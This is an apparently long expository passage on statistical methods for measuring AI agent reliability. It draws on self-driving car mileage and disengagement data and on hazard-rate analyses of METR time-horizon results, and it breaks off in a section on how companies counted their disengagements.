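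The same arithmetic makes some claims about self-driving cars almost impossible to test on the road. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one per 92 million miles. The cars would have to drive three times that distance, 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

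This is the best case, because real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock then asked how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. An estimate with that precision takes about 96 events:

number of events = (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were truly 20% safer than people, it would take 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating this, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance.

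Rates of more common events take far fewer miles to test. The fleet could drive 3.9 million miles in two months, and if it caused no reported injuries, that would be enough to show that self-driving cars cause them no more often than human drivers do. The injury and death rates for human drivers are uncertain too, since many injuries go unreported and the death rate had fallen by more than a third since 1994.

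*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two carmaking-industry studies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This inaccuracy doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the normal distribution, and it matters little for the 11 billion, which correspond to about 99 deaths. But it matters a great deal for very safe cars. For cars with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula behind the 11 billion gives only about 70 million miles, which can't be right because even cars with no deaths need 275 million.

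The corresponding numbers are more manageable for an agent that averages about 100 hours between interventions. Showing that it reaches 100 hours takes 300 hours without an intervention. Estimating its rate to within 20% takes about 9,600 hours, and it takes about 12,400 hours to have an 80% chance of showing that a new version needs 20% fewer interventions. A developer can also run many copies at once, which no carmaker can do. Showing that an agent destroys a customer's data no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without such an incident, which a thousand copies could complete in under two weeks. The bottleneck would be checking all that work for unnoticed damage.

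### California's disengagements as recurrent events

California's disengagement reports are the best public example of repeated interventions with a record of exposure, since they include each car's monthly mileage. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analysed reports from the four companies that tested extensively between December 2017 and November 2019, after the state had begun to require the exact date of each event.

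| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Its cars went 12,100 miles between disengagements on average, compared with 1,700 for Zoox.

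Hong and colleagues modelled the intensity for each car as

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance car i drove on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per 1,000 miles that all the company's cars share on that day. They tried three curves for λ₀(t) from software engineering, where developers use them to predict how quickly bugs will stop appearing. One of these, the Musa-Okumoto model, has the form

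λ₀(t) = b / (1 + abt)

so the rate starts at b and falls more and more slowly, or stays at b if a is zero. The other two, the Gompertz and Weibull models, put a ceiling on the expected number of failures. The researchers also fitted a spline, a flexible curve built from short pieces, to see whether the simpler curves missed anything.

Three of the four companies showed reliability growth. Over the two years, the estimated disengagement rate per 1,000 miles fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 at Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 at Cruise and from 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI. The best model for Zoox was a constant rate of about 0.6, which is the Musa-Okumoto curve with a equal to zero. Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is quite uncertain because its high starting rate is based on very little driving. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day.

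The researchers then tested whether some cars were more prone to disengagements than others from the same company. They multiplied each car's intensity by a frailty, a random factor with a mean of 1 that represents unrecorded differences between cars, and estimated how much this factor varied. It hardly varied, and the p-values for the four companies ranged from 0.84 to 0.997. A value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of a difference.

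This is plausible, since a company's cars presumably ran much the same software. But the evidence is weak, because Cruise had 154 disengagements among 304 cars, or about one for every two cars, so the test could miss fairly large differences.

### How Waymo's trend disappeared

Pan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Hong, reanalysed the same records in 2026 with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements by month and assumed that the rate per mile changes by the same percentage every month:

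expected disengagements = miles × exp(α + βt)

Here t is the month, and β is roughly the proportional change in the rate per month. A negative β means the cars are improving.

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. Waymo had about nine disengagements a month, so if the monthly counts were Poisson, their variance around the trend would be about nine. It was larger, which is called overdispersion. To measure it, Pan and colleagues divided the squared difference between each month's actual and expected counts by the expected count, added up the results, and divided the total by the number of months minus two, for the two parameters they had estimated. The result, φ, should be about 1 for Poisson counts, but was 2.03 for Waymo.

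When the variance of the counts is twice what the model assumes, the counts contain about half as much information. The standard error must then be multiplied by the square root of φ, which is 1.42 for Waymo. The estimate of β was −0.021, a decline of about 2% a month. With the ordinary standard error of 0.011, the estimate was 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline evidence of improvement. With the corrected standard error of 0.016, it was 1.3 standard errors below zero, which could easily be chance.

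| Company | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction, and Zoox remains flat. Pan and colleagues recommend that Waymo keep monitoring rather than report progress.

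The shape of the curve probably contributed to the disagreement about Waymo. Hong and colleagues' parameter estimates put Waymo's rate at 0.076 per 1,000 miles at the start, 0.094 after about eight months and 0.056 by the end. The rise is too uncertain to rely on by itself, but a model that allows only a steady percentage change averages it with the later fall, which weakens the estimated trend.

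The frailty test couldn't have detected the overdispersion, because it tests for differences between cars and the extra variation was between months. The spline fit Waymo's data considerably better than any of the smooth curves, which suggests that the rate moved up and down in ways those curves didn't capture. Pan and colleagues point out that their correction allows for the extra variation without explaining it. The variation could have come from clusters of events or from changes in the fleet or routes.

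Agents are likely to have the same problem. When an outside service breaks for an afternoon, every agent that depends on it may need help, so one failure can cause ten interventions. If an agent has 50 interventions in 1,000 hours, the 95% interval for its mean time between interventions is about 15 to 27 hours under the Poisson model. With a φ of 2, it widens to about 14 to 30 hours. An analyst can calculate φ from weekly counts of interventions and hours, so there is little reason to omit it.

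### Comparing agents that do different work

The companies' rates don't show whose software was best, because their cars drove on different roads. Cruise tested in San Francisco's urban traffic and Zoox in the city's downtown. The data that Hong and colleagues used don't record the type of road or the car's speed. Agents' intervention rates are hard to compare for the same reason when one agent gets harder tasks than another.

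Suppose two agents each work for 1,000 hours.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | | | |
| Hours | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Interventions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Mean time between interventions | 30 hours | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| **Agent B** | | | |
| Hours | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Interventions | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Mean time between interventions | 40 hours | 8 hours | 9.5 hours |

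B goes longer between interventions than A on both easy and hard tasks, yet A's overall figure is more than twice as high. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a comparison. A did mostly easy tasks and B mostly hard ones, perhaps because people trusted B more.

To compare them fairly, the evaluator gives both agents the same mix of tasks on paper. If w is the share of hours on easy tasks, the adjusted mean is

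1 / (w / easy mean + (1 − w) / hard mean)

With equal weights, the mean time between interventions is 8.6 hours for A and 13.3 hours for B. The formula averages the rates of intervention and then converts the result back into hours. Averaging the means directly would give 17.5 and 24 hours. These figures are too high because an agent that spends half its hours on each kind of task needs most of its interventions on the hard tasks.

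The weights should match the work the company plans to hand over. For a company whose agents will spend 90% of their time on easy tasks, the figures are 20 hours for A and 28.6 for B. B ranks higher with any weights because it is better on both kinds of task. If each agent were better on one kind, the ranking would depend on the weights, and the evaluator would have to publish the separate figures for each kind.

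The estimates are still uncertain after adjustment. B's average of 40 hours between interventions on easy tasks is based on five interventions, so the true figure could be from 17 to 123 hours. When the evidence from both kinds of task is combined, B needs about 35% fewer interventions than A for the same work, with a 95% interval from less than 1% fewer to 58% fewer. If φ were 2, the interval would run from 19% more to 65% fewer, and the evaluator could no longer be confident that B is better.

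Someone also has to label the tasks by difficulty, preferably before the agents start. A labeller who has seen the run will tend to rate a task as hard if the agent struggled with it. A bad agent would then seem to have had a difficult workload, and adjusting for difficulty would hide how much worse it is than the other agents.

With more than a few categories, some combinations will have almost no data. A regression model deals with this by assuming that each factor multiplies the intensity by a fixed amount. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, a paper that introduces a public collection of AI reliability data, write the model as

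λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each x describes the run, such as which agent did it or whether the task was hard, and each b is the logarithm of that factor's multiplier. Applied to A and B, the model would estimate one multiplier for the agent and one for the difficulty of the task. It assumes that B's advantage is the same on all tasks. In the example B needs 25% fewer interventions on easy tasks and 37.5% fewer on hard ones, which is close enough given how few interventions there are.

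### Differences between supervisors

Intervention rates depend on the supervisor as well as the task. Suppose two agents are identical, and a careful supervisor steps in every 10 hours with either agent, while a relaxed one steps in every 30. If the careful supervisor watches the first agent for 80% of its hours and the second for 20%, and the relaxed supervisor watches the rest, the mean time between interventions is 11.5 hours for the first agent and 21.4 for the second. The second agent looks almost twice as autonomous only because the relaxed supervisor watched it for more of its hours.

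Counting only necessary interventions, including missed ones, should in principle remove the difference between the rates measured under careful and relaxed supervisors. Evaluators would exclude the careful supervisor's extra interventions if they were unnecessary, and otherwise add the ones the relaxed supervisor missed. In practice, evaluators will count some unnecessary interventions and leave out some necessary ones. Supervisors also affect how much help an agent needs, for example by how well they prepare the task.

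The evaluator can add the supervisor to the regression if some supervisors have worked with both agents. If one team uses only A and another only B, no calculation can separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the team. Even with some overlap, the model adjusts only for factors recorded in the log. For instance, the evaluator can't tell from users' experience alone whether Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more because their tasks are harder.

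A frailty for each supervisor is useful when there are too many supervisors to estimate each one's effect separately. It accounts for the fact that 50 interventions by one nervous supervisor are weaker evidence about the agent than 50 interventions by 50 supervisors. But the standard frailty model assumes that a supervisor's frailty is unrelated to which agent they use. If cautious supervisors prefer agent A, the estimated effect of A on the intervention rate will still include part of the effect of their caution.

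### What randomised supervision would add

An evaluator can assign each new task to agent A or B with equal probability, and then to a randomly chosen supervisor. On average, both agents then get equally hard tasks and equally careful supervisors, even in respects that nobody recorded. Having every supervisor work with both agents on each kind of task is more efficient, because the evaluator can then compare the agents under the same supervisor.

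The company should toss the coin to assign a supervisor to each whole task, rather than to each hour within a task. A correction in the first hour may prevent a mistake in the third, so if supervisors switched halfway, the first one's help could improve the second one's figures. If the company wants to know how the agents do on long tasks, it should randomise supervisors across long tasks rather than wait for a few supervisors to accumulate many short ones.

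The evaluator could also randomise the amount of supervision. Suppose 100 runs have a supervisor and 100 similar runs don't. Supervisors step in during 30 of the supervised runs, and 10 of the 100 still fail, compared with 28 of the unsupervised runs. Supervision therefore prevented about 18 failures per 100 runs (95% interval 7 to 29), fewer than the 30 runs in which supervisors stepped in. This estimate doesn't require experts to judge which interventions were necessary or anyone to replay the runs, and it includes the effect of failures that supervisors missed.

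The 18 is a net figure, since a supervisor may also ruin a run that was going well. We can't tell from it which interventions made the difference or when in the run they came. The unsupervised runs would have to use copies of a company's systems for safety, and agents may meet different problems there. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the experiment. A company with a different mix of tasks would have to reweight the results, which it could do only for the kinds of task the experiment included.

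## Testing whether risk rises or falls during a run

Adding up one-hour runs, or calculating a safe period of neglect from a mean, is only valid if the hazard stays constant during a run. The hazard might fall once an agent has understood its task, or rise if the agent builds on its own mistakes. Most of the debate about this uses METR's time-horizon data, which record whether agents succeeded at software tasks that take humans from seconds to many hours. A hazard estimated from these data is a failure rate per hour of human work, not per hour that the agent runs.

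### A half-life for agents

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed that an agent's hazard stays constant during a task. He fitted an exponential curve to METR's success rates, and it matched them about as well as METR's own curve while using one parameter instead of two. If the exponential curve is right, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

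Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If every subtask carries the same independent risk, the probability of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. The explanation would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, since a repaired mistake would not cause the task to fail.

Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. GPT-5 fits less well, because its 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies 44 minutes at 80%, and METR measured 25. Humans fit worst, because their success rate of about half on 1.5-hour tasks implies 6% at 12 hours, and they succeeded more than 20% of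 the time.

Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting their earlier failures. He also pointed out that the human data combine people of different ability, and averaging several exponential curves gives a curve that falls more slowly than an exponential. He added in a footnote that the same could happen to agents if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

### Weibull curves

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

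S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ − 1), so it is constant if κ is 1, rises with t if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. If κ is 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time t doubles.

Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model and for humans, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton took these values to mean that both agents and humans become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that the risk falls faster for humans. More powerful models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no lower.

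That February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve, and each fitted better for seven models, so the Weibull curve was not clearly the right one. Hamilton also warned that task length and task difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data. This turned out to be the main problem with the argument.

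### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

Suppose an agent does 500 easy tasks with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and 500 hard tasks with a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour.

| Time | Easy runs left | Hard runs left | Hazard among all runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 0.55 per hour |
| 2 hours | 409 | 68 | 0.23 per hour |
| 5 hours | 303 | 3 | 0.11 per hour |

The pooled hazard falls by 80%, though no individual run has become safer. Most of the hard runs have failed, so nearly all the remaining runs are easy. The whole decline comes from frailty, meaning unrecorded differences in risk between runs, which Hong and colleagues looked for between test cars.

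METR compares tasks of different lengths, but mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect. If half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, the agent succeeds on 48% of two-hour tasks and 31% of five-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 48% at two hours would give only 16% at five. A Weibull curve through the two true success rates has a κ of 0.51, which looks like strong evidence of a falling hazard.

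Mixing easy and hard tasks can even hide a rising hazard. Suppose the hazard after t hours is 0.02t per hour on easy tasks and 2t per hour on hard ones. Every run's hazard triples between t = 1 and t = 3, but the pooled hazard falls from 0.56 to 0.06 per hour.

The pooled hazard is still the right one for a supervisor who can't tell which tasks are hard. A run that has lasted five hours without an intervention is probably on an easy task, so the supervisor can check it less often. But if the supervisor knows the task is hard, those five hours are no reason to check it less often. The effect of restarting the agent every hour with a clean history depends on the hazard within a run. Restarting helps if that hazard rises, does nothing if it is constant, and does harm if it falls.

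### What a time-horizon curve can't show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that no amount of data of this kind could establish a falling hazard within tasks. Zhao writes an agent's chance of success on a task of length t as

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's frailty, which varies from task to task, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. Hamilton's κ is the shape of the curve after averaging over tasks.

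By the theorem, a pooled Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any k that is at least κ, given a suitable spread of Z, but not from a smaller k. Mixing tasks can make the pooled curve flatter than the individual tasks' curves, but never steeper. A κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a k of 0.6 (a falling hazard), 1 (a constant hazard) or 2 (a rising hazard). Zhao obtained a κ of 0.53 in a simulation where every task had a constant hazard.

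The same result holds for METR's log-logistic curve, with its slope β in place of κ. One case is easy to check. If k is 1 and Z has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, averaging exp(−Zt/s) over all tasks gives

1 / (1 + t/s)

which is METR's curve with a β of 1. Every task in this mixture has a constant hazard, yet the pooled hazard falls throughout.

If β is greater than 1, k must be too, so the hazard rises within tasks. Zhao estimates that β is above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5. If METR's curve is the right one, those models' hazards were rising, whereas Hamilton's Weibull fits seemed to show them falling.

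The theorem requires the average of Z to be infinite whenever k is greater than the pooled shape. That only takes enough tasks on which the agent has practically no chance, however short they are, so the extreme spread of difficulty to which one might object is less strange than it sounds.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

METR finds that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task in this range, METR's usual six runs would all have the same result on only 3% of tasks, instead of about two-thirds.

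Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same result. If success depended only on how long the task takes a human and the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much this spread affects time horizons at high success rates. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. The hardest tasks lower the average success rate, so the agent averages 80% only when tasks are very short.

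Moss first argued that METR's published horizons described tasks of average difficulty and were therefore about ten times too long. METR staff replied in the comments that their curve already averages over all tasks of a given length, and Moss accepted the correction. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that some of the spread in difficulty Moss found came from errors in the human completion times, many of which are guesses. Where METR had both a guess and a measured time, only about 60% of guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. The spread in difficulty is clearly large, but its exact size is unknown.

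The apparent fall in risk caused by pooling different kinds of work is probably larger still in ordinary workplaces. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. If a company's log combines both kinds of work, its pooled hazard will fall steeply even if no agent gets safer during a run.

### What repeated runs add

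Running the agent several times on the same task makes it possible to separate k from the spread of Z, because both runs then have the same Z. If the runs are independent, the chance that two of them succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance of a single success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks. The curve for two successes is therefore the curve for one, shifted towards shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/k). On an axis where each unit is a doubling of task length, the shift is 1/k units.

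If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete two one-hour tasks as one two-hour task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, each probability is 48%, so this comparison correctly identifies the constant hazard that the Weibull fit missed. If the Weibull shape parameter k were 0.6, completing two one-hour tasks would be as likely as completing one 3.2-hour task. If k were 2, the equivalent single task would be 1.4 hours long.

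If the shift is small, runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Much of the pooled curve's gentle slope then comes from differences between tasks, and the curve for any single task must be steeper. In the extreme case, every task is either always solved or never solved, the two curves coincide, and 1/k is zero.

The test also works without assuming a Weibull shape within tasks. If the average hazard since the start never increases with length, the shift is at least one doubling. A shift reliably below one doubling therefore rules out a constant hazard and a hazard that only falls, but it doesn't show that the hazard rises at every point.

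### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied the test to both of METR's public data releases. The older one has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer one has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. Zhao excluded runs that crashed and counted a model as frontier if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes. Five models in the older release and ten in the newer one met that threshold.

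No model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so there was no sign of a falling hazard within tasks. The whole interval was below 1 for all five frontier models in the older release and nine of the ten in the newer one. The table shows some of the estimates.

| Model | Data release | 1/k | 95% interval | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Older | 0.27 | 0.12–0.48 | 3.7 |
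| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 0.45 | 0.21–0.80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | Newer | 0.46 | 0.27–0.76 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Newer | 0.36 | 0.21–0.56 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Newer | 0.53 | 0.29–0.93 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Newer | 0.74 | 0.51–1.07 | 1.3 |

These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, most obviously that runs of the same task are independent. If several runs start together and a server breaks, they will all fail for a reason unrelated to the task, and the extra agreement between their outcomes will look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from batches that started at least an hour apart. All five frontier models in the older release still had intervals below 1. In the newer release, only five models had enough such pairs, and three had intervals below 1.

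The newer results also depend on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten frontier models had an interval below 1. Smaller samples widen intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only timed tasks, and 0.98 with only tasks whose times were guessed. Some of the apparent rise in risk in the newer data may therefore come from combining two kinds of task. In the older release, three of the five frontier models still had intervals below 1 with only timed tasks.

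Random errors in measuring the human times would instead inflate the shift and hide a rising hazard. METR's choice of which tasks to run again could also bias the result. In one of Zhao's examples, where the chance that a task enters the analysis depends on both its difficulty and its length, a true shift of 1 appears as 1.73. The test also assumes that difficulty is spread the same way at every task length and that the pooled curve is log-logistic. A version without the log-logistic assumption gave intervals too wide to be useful.

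Even if all these assumptions hold, a k above 1 describes what happens during a run only if a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. METR can't test this with its data, because it never observes the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, k might be high because a task that takes a human twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent. This seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, because a k of 3.7 would otherwise mean that GPT-5's hazard grows more than sixfold each time its progress through a task doubles, which is hard to believe.

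Zhao's reanalysis therefore removes the evidence that agents' risk falls during a run. It also gives some weaker evidence that the risk didn't fall for the best models of 2025, but it doesn't show that it rose.

### Errors that breed errors

Experiments that follow the same task step by step can measure the hazard more directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

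Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because the model is trained to continue text plausibly, so it follows a history full of errors with more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible. But when the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfect on turn 100.

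In a survival curve, the hazard of a first error is calculated only from runs that have had no errors yet. For the largest models, that hazard hardly rose over 100 turns, and self-conditioning affected only what happened after the first mistake. Self-conditioning should therefore increase the number of repeated interventions more than it shortens the wait for the first one. It could still shorten that wait if an agent can make several small mistakes before it needs help.

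Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so it may be a small problem for agents built on reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues do report the effect in more realistic agent benchmarks, but adding numbers is very different from managing a code base.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar effect in agents that use small models. In at least 90% of the cases tested, an agent became more likely to write a command again after seeing it fail. About 83% of the effect came from the wording of the failed command, which stays in the agent's working record. The paper recommends that the software keep the diagnosis in that record but leave out the command.

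*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the hazard of three kinds of error separately. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time. It had to copy and add up some details, number each record, and say whether it had seen the record before. Over 20 runs, it never got the numbering wrong, and its error rate on the details was roughly stable. But the hazard of misjudging whether a record was a duplicate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

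Part of this rise came from the task, because only the second half required the model to recognise records it had last seen 300 steps earlier. The model missed no more repeats at the same short distances in the second half than in the first. But false alarms about new records also rose across all the runs, from one in the first half to 39 in the second. A single hazard for the whole agent would have averaged a rising risk with two fairly steady ones.

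Serval also tested recovery by changing one of the model's record numbers by ten. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct number before every record, all 20 runs returned to the correct numbers within two steps. An error can therefore persist until someone corrects it, even on a task the model otherwise does perfectly.

In real work, people often notice errors long after the agent makes them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace what caused the failure in 95 failed runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. The study included only failed runs, so it can't be used to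 estimate a hazard, and its labels depend on Claude's judgement.

A delay of this kind can produce a rising hazard by itself. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a clean run has a constant 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a constant 5% chance per step of failing. A clean run must pick up an error before it can fail, so the hazard of failure starts at zero. It rises to 1.1% per step after ten steps and 2.5% after 50, then levels off at 3%. If runs with an error also have a 25% chance per step of recovering, the hazard levels off below 0.5%, and about 60% of runs survive 100 steps instead of about 10%.

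Observational evidence that errors lead to more errors has the same weakness as the Weibull fits. Wang and colleagues cite a test of an older agent whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may have made later ones more likely, or the failed edits may have been on harder tasks. Experiments like the one by Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem because the researchers choose which runs to insert errors into.

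### The 99% point

The shape of the curve matters most for people who need high reliability. The table shows three agents with the same median of ten hours. The log-logistic curve has the same slope at the median as the Weibull curve.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
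| 90% | 91 minutes | 43 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

At 80% success, the longest time is about twice the shortest, and researchers could tell the curves apart with a moderate amount of data. At 99%, the longest is 17 times the shortest. A company that measured only the median and assumed a constant hazard would expect 1% of 8.7-minute tasks to fail. If the Weibull curve were right, about 5% would fail.

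Ord reports an even larger gap between the 99% horizons of the two curves, which fit METR's data about equally well. The horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under the log-logistic one, though the ratio depends on the fitted parameters. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to choose between the curves in the far tail, where perhaps one task in 10,000 fails.

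Someone who hands over a random mixture of tasks needs the success rate for that mixture, regardless of why the pooled hazard falls. A few very hard tasks reduce that rate even if every task has a constant hazard. Removing those tasks in advance could therefore increase reliability more than improving the agent would. The same agent's 99% point is about one minute in the mixture of easy and hard tasks, and six minutes with the hard tasks removed.

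### From human time to unsupervised hours

The times in that table would be periods of safe neglect only if they measured elapsed time. METR's data use human task time, so applying their shape to elapsed time is a further assumption. For example, an agent may do the first half of a job at eight times human speed and the second half at twice human speed. If its hazard per hour of human work is constant, its hazard per hour of running falls by three-quarters halfway through, because it is doing less work per hour.

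METR's scores also don't show when a failed run went wrong, so neither Hamilton's curves nor Zhao's test uses the moment when a human should have stepped in, which is needed to measure the time between interventions.

A company that logs its interventions can examine this moment directly, as long as it compares runs of the same task. The earlier example of easy and hard tasks applies here too, with each type of task now given a hazard per hour of running.

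| | Share needing help in the first hour | Share of the remaining runs needing help in the second hour |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 10% | 10% |
| Hard tasks | 63% | 63% |
| All tasks together | 36% | 25% |

The separate rows show that the agent's risk of needing help doesn't fall during a run, although the last row makes it look as if it does. A company usually can't label its tasks this neatly in advance, but it can run the same task many times from the same starting files and see in which hour each run needs help.

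If the second hour is riskier, either the work gets harder or the agent's own history is causing problems. To tell these apart, the company can save correct files from the halfway point and start some runs from them with no history and others with the agent's history from the first half. Both groups face the same remaining work, so any difference must come from the history. If 10% of the runs without the history and 20% of the runs with it needed help, the company would need about 200 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

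## What California's disengagement reports show about selective counting

For about a decade, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report their disengagements and mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Each company decided which takeovers met the definition of a disengagement, so the reports show how much the disengagement rate can vary when companies count their own interventions.

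### The reporting rule

The requirement dates from 2014. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of disengagements and drivers' reaction times, lists seven companies that filed the first reports, for September 2014 to November 2015. The legal definition is in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. A disengagement is a deactivation of the autonomous mode in one of two situations:

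- when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected"
- when "the safe operation of the vehicle" requires the test driver to take "immediate manual control"

For a car with no driver, a deactivation also counts if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public requires it.

Neither situation covers a driver who switches off the autonomous mode at the end of a shift. But whether the second applies depends on what would have happened if the driver had waited, which is also why necessary interventions are hard to identify. The driver has to judge this in a moment, and the company can judge it again, with more time, when it compiles the report.

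Companies with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. They listed each car's autonomous miles by month and, for disengagements, the kind of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. A company's first report could cover almost two years. Uber was testing in San Francisco in early 2018 but had no report due until January 2019, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Need Humans Less and Less, California Data Shows*.

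The rule also left out a lot of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation as excluded, along with driver-assistance systems, which fall below Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. Commercial services running under a deployment permit didn't have to report disengagements either.

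### How companies read the same words

Waymo's cars left autonomous mode far more often than its reports suggest. In its filing for 2016, quoted in Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*, Waymo put such events in the "many thousands" a year and called the vast majority routine, but it listed only 124. If "many thousands" means as few as 3,000, the listed events were about 4% of the total.

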